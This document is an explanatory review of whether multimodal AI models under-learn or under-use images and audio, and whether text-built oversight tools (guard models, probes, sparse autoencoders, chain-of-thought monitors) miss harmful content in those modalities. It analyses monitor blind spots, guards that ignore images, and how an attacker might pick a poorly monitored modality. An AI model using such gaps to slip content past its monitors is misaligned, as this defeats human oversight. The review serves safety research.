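# Do multimodal AI systems neglect one modality in ways that oversight misses?

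## The question, its terms and the argument behind it

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. Most well-known AI assistants are multimodal to some degree. For example, a user can attach a photograph to a question, speak instead of typing, or ask for a picture.

Few multimodal models handle all their modalities equally well. Developers often start from a language model and attach the other modalities to it, and the result tends to remain better at text. Researchers also designed most tools for overseeing AI models with text in mind. A monitor (any automatic check on a model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity) might therefore catch a harmful request in writing but miss the same request in a picture or recording. Whether this happens is hard to determine, partly because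 "the model neglects images" can mean several different things, only some of which are dangerous.

### Three ways to build a multimodal model

In the simplest design, late fusion, each modality has its own encoder, a network that turns raw input into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoders work separately and the model adds their outputs together near the end. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, analysed a small version that sorts items into classes from two inputs, say a photograph and a written description. In simplified notation, its score for each class is

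score = Σ σ(w · photo) + Σ σ(v · description)

where w and v are weights that the model learns, and σ is a function that lets large values through and squashes small ones towards zero. The class with the highest score wins. Nothing in this sum requires both halves to contribute. Huang and colleagues proved that, under simplified assumptions, joint training leaves some of the encoders under-learned, a process they named modality competition.

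Assistants that answer questions about pictures mostly use a different arrangement. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces one vector per patch. A projector, which is a small network, maps each of those vectors into the space where the language model holds its words. The language model then processes the patches as if they were words alongside the question:

picture → encoder → projector → [patch vectors; question] → language model → answer

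Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, built an extreme case by connecting GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and no vision of its own, to an image encoder with 400 million. They kept both fixed and trained only a projector of 50 million parameters between them. All the image information GLM-5.2 receives passes through this projector, which is about 15,000 times smaller than the language model.

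*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) describes the training recipe behind Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and LLaVA, which also updates the language model, usually on questions about images. Even then, the modalities can stay rather separate. Singh and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral a shape-counting task, once as a picture and once as the code that draws it. Both models did well on the picture, but on the code they did about as badly as text-only versions of the same language models.

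A unified model can both read and generate images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) groups these models by how they generate images. Chameleon and Janus cut images into tokens, units like the word-pieces of a language model, and predict them one after another. Transfusion and BAGEL process text and images in one network but generate images by diffusion, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 are less tightly integrated, with a language model that can read images passing its internal states to a separate image generator.

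*UniG2U-Bench* (2026) classifies models by training instead, and reserves the term "end-to-end" for those that learn to read and draw together using shared parameters. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, found models that can draw a concept but fail to describe it, although one might expect an end-to-end model to express its knowledge equally well in words or pictures.

### What each oversight tool reads

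A content classifier, or guard model, is a separate model that reads the user's request, the assistant's reply, or both, and labels them safe or unsafe. It has no access to the guarded model's internals. Recent guards return more than a label. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also names the rules that the content breaks and writes an explanation. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, takes the rules as an input, so an operator can change them without retraining the guard.

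A probe works from the inside. As a model processes a request it produces a vector of internal activity, a hidden state, for every token, and a probe is a small classifier that reads those vectors. The simplest kind multiplies each hidden state x by a learned vector w and averages the results:

probe score = average over tokens of (w · x)

If the score passes a threshold, the system raises a flag. The check adds almost no computation because the model has already computed its hidden states. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed comparably to classifiers made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed.

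A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads the same kind of internal activity, but without a target such as "cyberattack" to look for. It is a pair of small functions. One expands the activity vector x into a much longer list of features f, and the other rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), and rebuilt x = W₂f + b₂

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active features, so only a few features respond to any one input. Researchers then label each feature by looking at what activates it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides a large public set of these for Google's Gemma 3 models.

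Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that read this text and flag signs of harm. They argue that this method is most likely to work on hard tasks, where a model needs the written steps as working memory, but warn that the written reasoning is an incomplete record. If a model is given a picture or a sound, a monitor that reads only the reasoning learns only what the model wrote about it.

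### Three kinds of neglect

A modality can be *badly learned*. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a late-fusion classifier on images and text, then tested its image encoder on its own. For some classes, including "fabric" and "business", accuracy fell to zero, although a model trained only on images had recognised them. Joint training had left no usable image features for those classes, so the classifier could not have been ignoring such features. The photographs were ordinary, and a human reviewer or a competent image monitor could have read them easily.

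A modality can also be *learned but under-used*, meaning that its information reaches the model but has too little effect on the answer. A standing tendency to under-use other modalities in favour of text is called text dominance. Lee and colleagues give a possible example from BLINK, a set of visual tests. When judging relative reflectance, GLM-5.2 scored 28.4% with the image and about 42.5% without it. The researchers interpret this as the model's prior, the answer it would give from the text alone, overriding the visual information it received. Misreading the image could equally explain the score.

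Their better evidence that visual information reaches the language model comes from inside the system. A simple probe on the projector's output, before any processing by the language model, distinguished an object from its background with an AUC of 0.96 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). If a model has that information and still answers from the text, its encoder is not at fault. Its overseers need not be at fault either, since an outside classifier can inspect the same picture.

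Finally, a modality can be *unread by overseers* even when the model handles it well. Moderators commonly transcribe speech and classify the transcript, for example, but *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transcript drops hostile tone, urgency and background noise. A model that processes the audio directly can respond to all of these. Guards for other modalities have similar gaps: in the *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tests, some guard models read only the text of requests that also contained an image or a video.

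Harm can also get past oversight when every modality is monitored. *OmniGuard* gives the example of the sentence "I want to fly" next to a photograph of a person standing on a rooftop. A text monitor and an image monitor would each pass their half, even if both were flawless.

These kinds of neglect are worth distinguishing because fixing one does little to fix the others. A better image encoder doesn't help a monitor that receives only a transcript, and even a very good monitor won't improve a classifier's ability to recognise fabric.

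They can still occur together, for example when a monitor has the same weakness as the model it checks. This is possible because many monitors are themselves multimodal models. The two *OmniGuard* guards, for instance, started out as general-purpose Qwen2.5-Omni models. The *SingGuard* training set has about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 multimodal ones. *GuardReasoner-Omni* tested the general-purpose model Qwen3-Omni as a guard against harmful prompts. Its F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, with 100 as perfect) averaged 77 on text, 47 on images, 45 on video and 84 on audio. Text therefore does not always score highest, though these averages come from different benchmarks and some may be easier than others.

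### The argument, and where it is weakest

The worry about harmful content in neglected modalities rests on four premises:

1. Training leaves a model's modalities unequal, usually with text ahead.
2. Developers and researchers build most oversight tools on the dominant modality.
3. Tools built that way work worse on the other modalities.
4. The model can still understand and act on content in those other modalities.

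If all four hold, harmful content can pass unseen through a modality that the model can use and its overseers cannot.

The second premise holds better for some tools than for others. It is strongest for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) notes that most such studies look at purely language-based models, and McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs on activity from text, although the larger Gemma 3 models also accept images. The premise is weaker for content classifiers, since just over half (12 of 23) of the guard models that *GuardReasoner-Omni* compares on harmful prompts handle only text.

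The third premise does not follow from the second. A tool built on text could also work on pictures if the model ends up representing a photograph of a dog in much the same way as the word "dog". There is some evidence that this happens, at least late in processing. Lee and colleagues compared the average image vector in GLM-5.2 with the average text vector, using cosine similarity, on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.91 by layer 77. But the averages can align even when the representations of particular harmful concepts do not. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If a change in length can make probes perform worse, a change from words to pixels might well do so too.

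The main objection, though, is to the fourth premise, because harm is unlikely to come through a modality that the model barely uses. If a model cannot make out the instructions in a recording, it hardly matters that the monitor cannot either. The neglect that causes a gap in oversight might therefore also make that gap harmless.

This objection is partly right, and a little arithmetic shows how far. For harmful content in a given modality, let u be the chance that the model understands and acts on it, and let m be the chance that the monitor misses it when the model does. Then

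exposure = u × m

is the chance that a harmful item both takes effect and escapes notice. The numbers below are invented, purely to show how the product behaves.

| Modality (invented numbers) | u | m | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| Images | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| A barely learned modality | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The monitor does worst on the barely learned modality, where it misses 90% of what matters, yet exposure there is slightly lower than for text. Compared with text, m is 18 times higher and u is almost 20 times lower, so the two changes nearly cancel. For images, the monitor misses six times as much as it does for text, but the model loses less than a fifth of its ability to act, so exposure rises almost fivefold. The danger lies in this middle case, where the model reads a modality quite well but the monitor does not, and an attacker who can choose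 the modality will look for one like this.

The same formula covers outputs if u is the chance that the model produces the harmful content. In this case, a modality that safety training has neglected can still carry harmful content well. *UniSAFE* (2026) reports that attempts to get unsafe content out of GPT-5 succeeded on average 8.1% of the time for text outputs and 32.97% for image outputs. These figures don't measure m, because they cover what the model produced and not what a monitor would have caught.

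Tests of monitors usually report recall, the share of all harmful content that the monitor catches, and the difference in recall between modalities is the recall gap. Recall alone does not determine m, because m counts only the misses on content that the model can act on. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model can act on 80 of 100 harmful images and its monitor misses 40 of the 100. If the misses are spread evenly, 32 of them are among the 80 usable images, and exposure is 0.32. If the misses instead include all 20 images that the model cannot use, only 20 are among the usable 80, and exposure is 0.20. Recall is 60% in both cases. A monitor that shares the model's weakness therefore leaves less exposure than its recall suggests, and one with a different weakness can leave more. Probes share some of the model's blind spots automatically, because content that leaves no trace in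 the model's hidden states can neither set off the probe nor influence the answer.

The value of u also varies within a modality. Lee and colleagues trained their projector partly on maths problems that reached the model only as pictures of text, so it had to read the image to earn its reward. Such a model may well read typed words in a picture almost as reliably as typed words in the prompt. But on BLINK questions that involve several images at once, the images raised GLM-5.2's accuracy only from 37.8% to 39.6%. A harmful request typed into an image and one that depends on comparing two photographs both count as image content, but the objection applies only to the second.

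A low u can also be temporary. Lee and colleagues kept the language model and image encoder fixed and trained the projector on 1,000 examples of visual correspondence, which means matching a point in one picture to the same point in another. Accuracy on the BLINK version of the task rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. If a similar update raised u for the barely learned modality in the table from 0.05 to 0.50, and nobody retrained the monitor, exposure would rise from 0.045 to 0.45, almost twice the figure for images.

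## How joint training leaves one modality under-learned

A network trained on two kinds of input often does worse than one trained on only the better of the two, even though training could match the single-input network by setting the weights on the extra input to zero. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise human actions in Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 videos in 400 classes. A network given only the video frames classified 72.6% of held-out videos correctly. When they added the soundtrack and trained both encoders together, accuracy fell to 71.4%. When they also added optical flow (a record of movement between frames), it fell to 70.0%.

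Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting, which means learning patterns in the training data that do not hold elsewhere. The network trained jointly on frames and sound made fewer errors on the training videos than the frames-only network, but more on new videos. The audio encoder overfitted most and the frame encoder least, so no single training schedule suited both. Standard remedies barely helped. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, put the joint network only 0.3 points above the frames-only one, and pretraining did not help.

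Huang and colleagues proposed a more basic cause, modality competition: joint training can fail to learn some of the features at all.

### From a small random lead to a missing modality

Their proof starts from an artificial dataset with K classes and two modalities, where each class has one telltale feature in each modality. For a class of cotton goods, say, this could be a weave pattern in the photograph and a word in the title. In modality r (1 or 2), an item is

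X_r = M_r z_r + noise

The columns of M_r are the features, and z_r is a list of K numbers that gives the strength of each feature in this item. Most of the numbers are zero, which makes this a "sparse coding" model.

In most items, the feature of the true class is the strongest one present. But with a small probability μ_r, that feature is weak and stray features of other classes outweigh it. Huang and colleagues call such an item "insufficient" in that modality. For example, a blurred photograph with a clear title would be insufficient as an image but not as text. These are the items on which a second modality should help.

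The network is the late-fusion classifier from the previous section, with a smoothed ReLU as its function σ. An ordinary ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and then rises in a straight line, whereas this version has a curved foot:

- σ(x) = 0 for x ≤ 0
- σ(x) = x^q / (q β^(q−1)) for x between 0 and β
- σ(x) = x − β(1 − 1/q) for x ≥ β

β is a small threshold and q is an integer of at least 3. On the curved part, the slope is proportional to x^(q−1), so a neuron that responds weakly to a feature learns little from it.

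Training is by gradient descent, which nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. For one training item, the nudge to a neuron of the true class is

change in w = η × (1 − p) × σ′(w · X_r) × X_r

where η is the step size, σ′ is the slope of σ, and p is the probability that the whole network currently gives to the true class. Two of these factors drive the proof. The slope σ′ turns a small lead into a large one, and the remaining error, 1 − p, then takes away the loser's chance to catch up.

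The weights start at random, so for each class one modality happens to have a neuron that lines up slightly better with its feature. Call the best alignment in modality r Γ_r. Early in training it grows at each step by roughly

Γ_r ← Γ_r + η A Γ_r^(q−1)

where A is roughly constant. With q = 3, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the current value. For a toy case, let an image weight start at 0.012 and a text weight at 0.010, and let each grow at a rate exactly equal to its square. The solution is w(t) = 1 / (1/w(0) − t), which gives:

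| Time | Image weight | Text weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 1.5 |
| 75 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 3.0 |
| 82.3 | 1.000 | 0.057 | 17.7 |

If each weight had grown in proportion to its size instead, the ratio would have stayed at 1.2, and the text weight would have been 0.83 when the image weight reached 1.

A modality that starts with a smaller weight can still win if its signal is strong enough. If the text feature were 30% stronger in the training data, the text weight would grow at 1.3 times its square, and text would win because 1.3 × 0.010 is more than 0.012. But Huang and colleagues proved that even a modality with a much weaker signal has a real chance of starting with a large enough weight to win a class.

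At full speed, the image weight would reach 1 at about time 82 and the text weight at time 99, so the image lead would only delay the text by about 17 units. But by time 82 the image features fit the training items and p is close to 1. Because the two modalities share a single prediction, the factor 1 − p has shrunk for both. If that factor averaged 0.01 from then on, the text weight would take about 1,700 more units to reach 1, twenty times as long as all the training before it. In the proof, the losing modality stays near its random starting level until the training error has almost vanished.

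### What the theorems state

Theorem 5.1 covers a network trained on modality r alone. With high probability,

training error = 0 and test error = (1 ± o(1)) μ_r

where o(1) stands for a quantity that vanishes as the number of classes grows. The network therefore learns everything the modality has to offer, and practically all its mistakes are on insufficient items.

Theorem 5.2 covers joint training. The training error is again zero, so nothing looks wrong from the outside. But suppose someone takes out the encoder for one modality and tests it by itself. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that modality 1 and modality 2 win, then

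test error of encoder 1 alone ≥ 1/K, with probability p₂

and the same holds with the numbers swapped. The two chances add up to almost 1, and neither is negligible. Huang and colleagues describe an error of 1/K as almost random guessing, but someone guessing among K classes would be wrong far more often, with an error of 1 − 1/K. A classifier that failed completely on one class and was perfect on the rest would have an error of about 1/K. The theorem guarantees a hole in the encoder's knowledge, which may be a small one.

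Corollary 5.3 gives the cost to the joint network:

joint test error ≈ p₁ μ₁ + p₂ μ₂

The joint network's error is a weighted average of the two single-modality errors, so it can't be meaningfully lower than the smaller one. With invented values of μ₁ = 1%, μ₂ = 4%, p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.3, the joint network gets 1.9% of items wrong, almost twice as many as a network trained on modality 1 alone. A network that had learned both modalities properly could use one whenever the other was insufficient. If these failures were independent, both modalities would be insufficient on only 0.04% of items.

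One weak point is that the proof relies on σ curving near zero. A plain ReLU has a constant slope for positive inputs, so in a one-layer encoder a well-aligned neuron would not learn faster than a poorly aligned one, and the runaway growth would not follow in the same way. Huang and colleagues defend the choice by pointing to experiments in which networks with polynomial activations performed about as well as ReLU networks. Those results make the model more plausible but don't extend the proof to ReLU networks.

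### Which modality loses in practice

The experiment behind the "fabric" and "business" example used about 600,000 products, each with a photograph and a title. Huang and colleagues gave each modality a six-layer transformer (the type of network used in language models), added the two outputs and trained everything together. They then froze each encoder and trained a new linear classifier on its output, which is how they obtained the zero scores. Joint training had also weakened the text encoder on some classes. This fits the theory, in which the modalities compete separately in each class. But the researchers did not trace the losses back to random leads at the start of training, so the experiment supports the predicted outcome better than the mechanism.

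It would be convenient for an auditor if the same modality always lost. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, found no such rule. To measure how much a modality suffers from competition, they first trained a reference model without the other modality. They then tried to predict the reference model's outputs, C, from the joint model's last layer of features, using a linear function f. Their competition strength is

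d = Σ (C − f)² / Σ (C − average C)²

A value of 0 means the joint model's features fully preserve what the modality would have contributed without competition, and 1 means they preserve nothing a linear function can recover.

Li and colleagues used the same architecture for two of their datasets that combine sound and pictures. CREMA-D has recordings of actors expressing six emotions, and AV-MNIST pairs degraded images of digits with audio. The table gives their late-fusion results, and the last column shows the effect of a balancing method described below.

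| Dataset and modality | Accuracy trained alone | Accuracy within joint model | Competition strength | Accuracy after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, audio | 62.6% | 57.1% | 0.46 | 48.6% |
| CREMA-D, visual | 75.9% | 22.7% | 0.76 | 57.9% |
| AV-MNIST, audio | 39.6% | 16.1% | 0.78 | 38.9% |
| AV-MNIST, visual | 65.1% | 55.8% | 0.14 | 63.7% |

Vision was the more informative modality in both datasets, but joint training favored it only in AV-MNIST and left it badly under-learned in CREMA-D. The problem was not limited to late fusion. When Li and colleagues merged the two modalities early in the network, visual accuracy in CREMA-D fell to 16.9%, about chance for six emotions.

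Li and colleagues calculated the figures for accuracy within the joint model by replacing one modality with zeros and seeing how the output changed, so a low figure could mean that the features are poor or that the model gives them little weight. The competition strength is better evidence of poor features because it is calculated from the features themselves.

Overall accuracy can hide an under-learned modality. The joint AV-MNIST model scored 69.8%, higher than either modality alone, even though its audio side had lost more than half its accuracy. A developer who checked only whether adding the second modality improved overall accuracy would have concluded that training had gone well.

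### Balancing the gradients

Most remedies target the shared error signal. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detached and Interactive Multimodal Learning* that the signal for the correct class depends only on the combined prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice recording alone gives the correct emotion a probability of 0.9 and the face alone gives it 0.3. The visual encoder would receive an error signal of 0.7 if trained alone, but only about 0.1 if trained jointly, because the voice already brings the combined probability to about 0.9.

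A simple correction is to slow the leader down. As Huang and Wei, in *Balanced Multimodal Learning*, explain, a 2022 method called on-the-fly gradient modulation compares how strongly each modality supports the correct answer, then shrinks the updates to the stronger one. It also adds random noise, because smaller updates reduce the randomness that helps a network generalise. The adaptive version by Li and colleagues multiplies each modality's update by

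κ = exp(−α (r − τ))

where r is the modality's current strength relative to the others, τ is a running reference for that strength, and α sets how hard the method intervenes. With α = 1, a modality at r = 1.5 against a reference of 1.2 would have its updates cut to 74% of their normal size. A modality below its reference gets larger updates. Comparing each modality with its own history, instead of demanding equal contributions, allows for the fact that some modalities carry more information.

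On CREMA-D, the method raised the joint model's accuracy from 61.1% to 78.5%. But most of that gain made up for accuracy lost to joint training, since the visual network alone had scored 75.9%. The visual side recovered only part of its lost accuracy, and the audio side got worse. On two larger systems with more elaborate fusion, the method added about one percentage point.

Gradient-Blending, Wang and colleagues' method, gives each modality its own classifier and error signal in addition to the joint one. It weights each signal by G/O², where G is how much the modality has recently improved on held-out data and O is how much its overfitting has grown. On Kinetics, the network with frames and sound reached 74.7% accuracy with fixed weights and 75.8% with regularly updated ones, against 72.6% for frames alone. The method does not transfer reliably. When Li and colleagues applied it to CREMA-D,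 overall accuracy rose by less than a percentage point and the visual side's accuracy fell to chance.

Fan and colleagues trained the encoders separately. On CREMA-D, averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks gave 82.7%, compared with 70.8% for their jointly trained network. On AVE, a dataset of audio-visual events, averaging did no better than joint training (69.4% against 69.7%). Separate training rules out competition, but it also prevents the encoders from learning from each other, so they added a shared classifier and a way to pass useful features between the modalities. This method beat joint training on both datasets, with 83.7% on CREMA-D and 75.4% on AVE.

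### Large models trained on mixed data

All of this concerns fairly small classifiers. In the proof by Huang and colleagues, each modality has an encoder as big as the one it would have if trained alone, so an under-learned modality lacks error signal, not capacity. In large models, text and images can pass through the same weights and so compete for capacity as well, though a bigger model should reduce that competition.

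Scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss (its prediction error) to its size and training data, offer a way to check. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran over 250 experiments on models with 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They converted everything, including speech and images, into tokens and trained single models to predict them. For two modalities with datasets D₁ and D₂ and a model of N parameters, they fitted

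joint loss = ½ [L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A/N^α + B/(|D₁| + |D₂|)^β

The bracket holds the losses of two separate models, each of size N. C is the most that the modalities can help each other, and the last two terms are the increase in loss from competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where this increase equals C the competition barrier. For speech and text, they predicted that reaching it with the least compute would take about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on slightly more than 45 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier.

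This is encouraging, but the barrier is based on the average of the two losses. A model could cross it even if one modality did worse than it would have alone, as long as the other gained more. Average losses in these experiments also fell smoothly during training, which hid pauses in individual modalities. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, the speech loss stopped improving for roughly 15,000 steps. Such pauses were rarer in larger models.

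Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch on images and text, with up to 4 billion active parameters. Models with and without a separate image encoder reached about the same loss for the same computation. The loss on image captions fell faster with added computation than the loss on plain text, so there was no sign of image-related learning falling behind. But a falling caption loss is only indirect evidence that a model has learned the images well, because these models output only text and can predict part of a caption from the words before it.

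In *Beyond Language Modeling*, the most optimistic recent study, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) call modality competition "largely solvable". They trained models to both read and generate images, without starting from an existing language model. Adding an equal amount of raw video to 520 billion tokens of text slightly improved text prediction on the main test set. Adding captioned images harmed it, which they attribute to the captions' unusual style, not the pictures.

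Architecture made a larger difference. Giving text and images separate feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token individually, improved both text prediction and image generation. A mixture of experts, where each layer contains many small sub-networks and the model learns which few to use for each token, did better still. At the largest computing budget in the scaling tests, mixture-of-experts models trained on both modalities came close to matching models specialised in one.

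This result may not generalize, for two reasons. First, Tong and colleagues used a frozen, pretrained image encoder in most experiments, so their models did not have to learn image features from scratch. When they used raw pixels instead, the quality of generated images fell, but accuracy on questions about images fell comparatively little. Second, their models had to generate images as well as text, so their image loss stayed high until they learned about images, however well they predicted text. In a model that outputs only text, visual learning depends on whatever error remains in its text predictions.

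The same study also found that the optimal amount of training data grows faster with scale for vision than for language. In dense models, which use all their weights on every token, it grew as C^0.63 for vision and C^0.53 for language, where C is the computing budget. Relative to a model with 1 billion parameters, the optimal ratio of image data to text data is 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters and 51 times higher at 1 trillion. Developers of very large dense models would therefore have to under-train vision or use far more compute than necessary on language. With a mixture of experts, the exponents are closer, at 0.64 for vision and 0.59 for language. The ratio is then only about 5 and 10 times higher at the same model sizes, counting the parameters active for each token.

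Other recent studies give more reason to doubt that the problem is solved. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that simple tasks in one modality help the other, while complex tasks compete for capacity and do more harm than good. Like Tong and colleagues, it finds that separate feed-forward layers reduce the competition. *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models* (2026) argues that models which turn images into tokens and treat them just like text inevitably make competition worse, and proposes a change to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Together, these studies suggest that scale and good design can greatly reduce competition, but neither automatically removes it.

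### Information that exists only in the combination

A model can also learn each modality well and still miss information that depends on both. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) split the information about an answer into four parts: what either modality can supply, what only the first supplies, what only the second supplies, and synergy, which requires both. In one experiment, a model received four digits as images and four as speech. One task was to add the final image digit to the final spoken digit and give the last digit of the sum, which neither input reveals alone.

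Ma and Narayanan kept the amount of data per modality fixed and varied how much of it came in matched pairs of images and recordings. Unpaired data never helped the model compute the sum. Performance stayed at chance until the model had about 2,900 different pairs and had seen paired examples about 40,000 times, counting repeats. When all the pairs came at the start of training, the model learned the task and then forgot it.

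The "I want to fly" message beside a photograph of a rooftop is an example of synergy. If the finding carries over from these small models, a guard model could train on many harmful texts and harmful images and still miss such cases for lack of paired examples.

### Assistants with a pretrained image encoder

The proof's starting conditions do not apply to assistants that attach a pretrained image encoder to a language model, because the encoder has already learned image features before joint training begins. Huang and colleagues suggest this helps explain why pretraining succeeds. The encoder may still have gaps from its own training, but later competition with text did not cause them.

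The projector, however, usually starts untrained, so a problem similar to the fading error signal could arise there. If the language model can already guess an answer from the question, little error is left to teach the projector what the image adds. Many questions about images can be guessed this way. On VQA-v2, a widely used set of such questions, Ma and Narayanan's estimates imply that the question alone supplied about 89% of the information their small classifier could extract about the answer. A stronger image model would presumably have extracted more from the images, but the imbalance is large.

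On this reasoning, a projector should learn what its training questions require and may miss the rest. The visual correspondence result from GLM-5.2 fits this. Lee and colleagues more than doubled accuracy by training only the projector, so the frozen encoder must already have carried much of the necessary information. They did not test whether a fading error signal caused the original weakness, which a lack of relevant training examples would explain equally well.

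## How language models under-use images and audio they have encoded

A multimodal model can encode an image accurately and still give the answer it would have given without it. This is possible because the model combines evidence from every input with what it learned in training before it chooses each word. Suppose a user uploads a drawing of a dog with five legs and asks how many legs it has. In this invented example, general knowledge about dogs adds 5 to the model's score for "four", and the picture adds 3 to its score for "five". Softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, then gives "four" a probability of 88%. The picture has raised the probability of "five" from under 1% to 12%, but the model will still most likely give the wrong answer.

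How much an image contributes to the model's output depends partly on attention, the step in which a transformer passes information between tokens. When the model produces a word, it gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information in those tokens. If the image tokens have tiny weights, little of their information enters the average. Researchers can easily record these weights in an open model, so it is tempting to use them to measure how much the model uses each modality.

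### Attention to text and to everything else

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, define two measures of this kind. Let A_T be the total attention that text tokens receive while the model writes its answer, and A_O the total for all other input tokens. Let N_T and N_O be the numbers of tokens. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) compares the average text token with the average non-text token:

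MDI = (A_T / N_T) / (A_O / N_O)

The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) compares the text's share of attention with its share of the tokens:

AEI = [A_T / (A_T + A_O)] / [N_T / (N_T + N_O)]

Both equal 1 if attention is spread in proportion to token count, and higher values mean that text gets more than its proportional share. Suppose a prompt has 50 text tokens and 500 image tokens, and each modality receives half the attention. The average text token gets 0.5/50 = 0.01 and the average image token gets 0.5/500 = 0.001, so the MDI is 10. Text has 50% of the attention and 9.1% of the tokens, so the AEI is 5.5. For the MDI to fall to 1, the image would need 91% of the attention. It isn't obvious that a good model should give the image that much, since most of a photograph is usually irrelevant to any one question.

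Wu and colleagues computed both measures for ten model-test pairs, covering images, video, audio, time series (such as sensor readings) and graphs (networks of linked items). The table shows five of these pairs, with attention averaged over each model's last two layers.

| Model and modality | Text tokens | Other tokens | MDI | AEI | Share of attention on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 119 | 3,584 | 33.10 | 14.24 | 54.4% |
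| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 15 | 2,339 | 157.53 | 76.26 | 50.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, audio | 71 | 80 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 49.3% |
| ChatTS-14B, time series | 67 | 33 | 3.52 | 1.37 | 7.6% |
| GraphGPT-7B, graphs | 597 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 14.0% |

Measured by MDI, text dominated every modality except graphs, and the imbalance was very large for video. In every pairing, the MDI was higher in the last layers than in the first, although in the largest Qwen model it peaked at 92 in the middle layers and then fell to 24.

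The models rank quite differently in the last column. VideoLLaMA3 has by far the highest MDI, yet its video tokens together received just over half of all attention. ChatTS has a modest MDI but put less than 8% of its attention on the time series. GraphGPT, the one model that supposedly favours the non-text modality, put 86% of its attention on text. A high MDI shows that the average non-text token receives little attention, but the modality as a whole can still receive much of the total.

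### Adding and removing tokens

Wu and colleagues attribute text dominance largely to redundancy. An encoder turns a picture or video into many overlapping tokens, and attention spreads thinly across them. To test this, they kept the text fixed and gave the models one, five and ten copies of the same non-text tokens. The late-layer MDI rose from 1.16 to 6.73 and then 8.70 for audio, and from 3.52 to 9.28 and then 16.25 for time series. For graphs it rose from 0.20 to 0.69 and then 1.35, shifting from graph dominance to text dominance even though the copies added no new information.

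Much of this follows from the MDI's definition, however. Ten copies multiply N_O by ten, so the MDI would have risen tenfold if the recording's total attention had stayed the same. It rose only 7.5-fold, so the ten copies together received about a third more attention, relative to the text, than the single copy had. Token count drives the MDI, but in this experiment extra tokens did not make the model attend less to the recording as a whole.

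The pruning experiment is more informative because it also measured accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B normally receives 576 tokens per image, and Wu and colleagues removed 90% of them on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images that excludes those answerable from text alone. Accuracy was 33.7% when they kept the tokens that the image encoder weighted most heavily, about the same as the 33.2% with all tokens, but it fell to 30.3% when they removed tokens at random. The late-layer MDI fell from 15.63 to about 3.5 in both cases, so lowering it evidently did not improve accuracy by itself, and accuracy depended on which tokens were kept. The result suggests that most of LLaVA's image tokens were redundant for these questions, and that a low average weight per token can be harmless.

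### Does low attention mean low influence?

Wu and colleagues also asked whether models favour text when the image is less useful. They sorted the MMMU-Pro questions into five equal groups by LLaVA's MDI and tested the model with and without the images. Adding the images lowered accuracy from 20% to 15% in the group with the lowest MDI, but raised it from 10% to 30% in the group with the highest. Accuracy depended most on the images on the questions where the model's attention most favoured text.

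Wu and colleagues conclude that the model attends least to images when its answers depend on them most. But the result casts at least as much doubt on the MDI as on the model. If a high MDI meant that LLaVA was not using the image, removing the image should have changed little, but the model lost two thirds of its correct answers. One possible explanation is that text tokens placed after an image can collect information from it in the early layers, so that later attention to text also carries visual information. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from one model and one test, and they describe both indices as diagnostic statistics, not causal measures of a modality's importance. Methods that remove each modality in turn and record how the answer changes, including those based on Shapley values, come closer to measuring each modality's influence.

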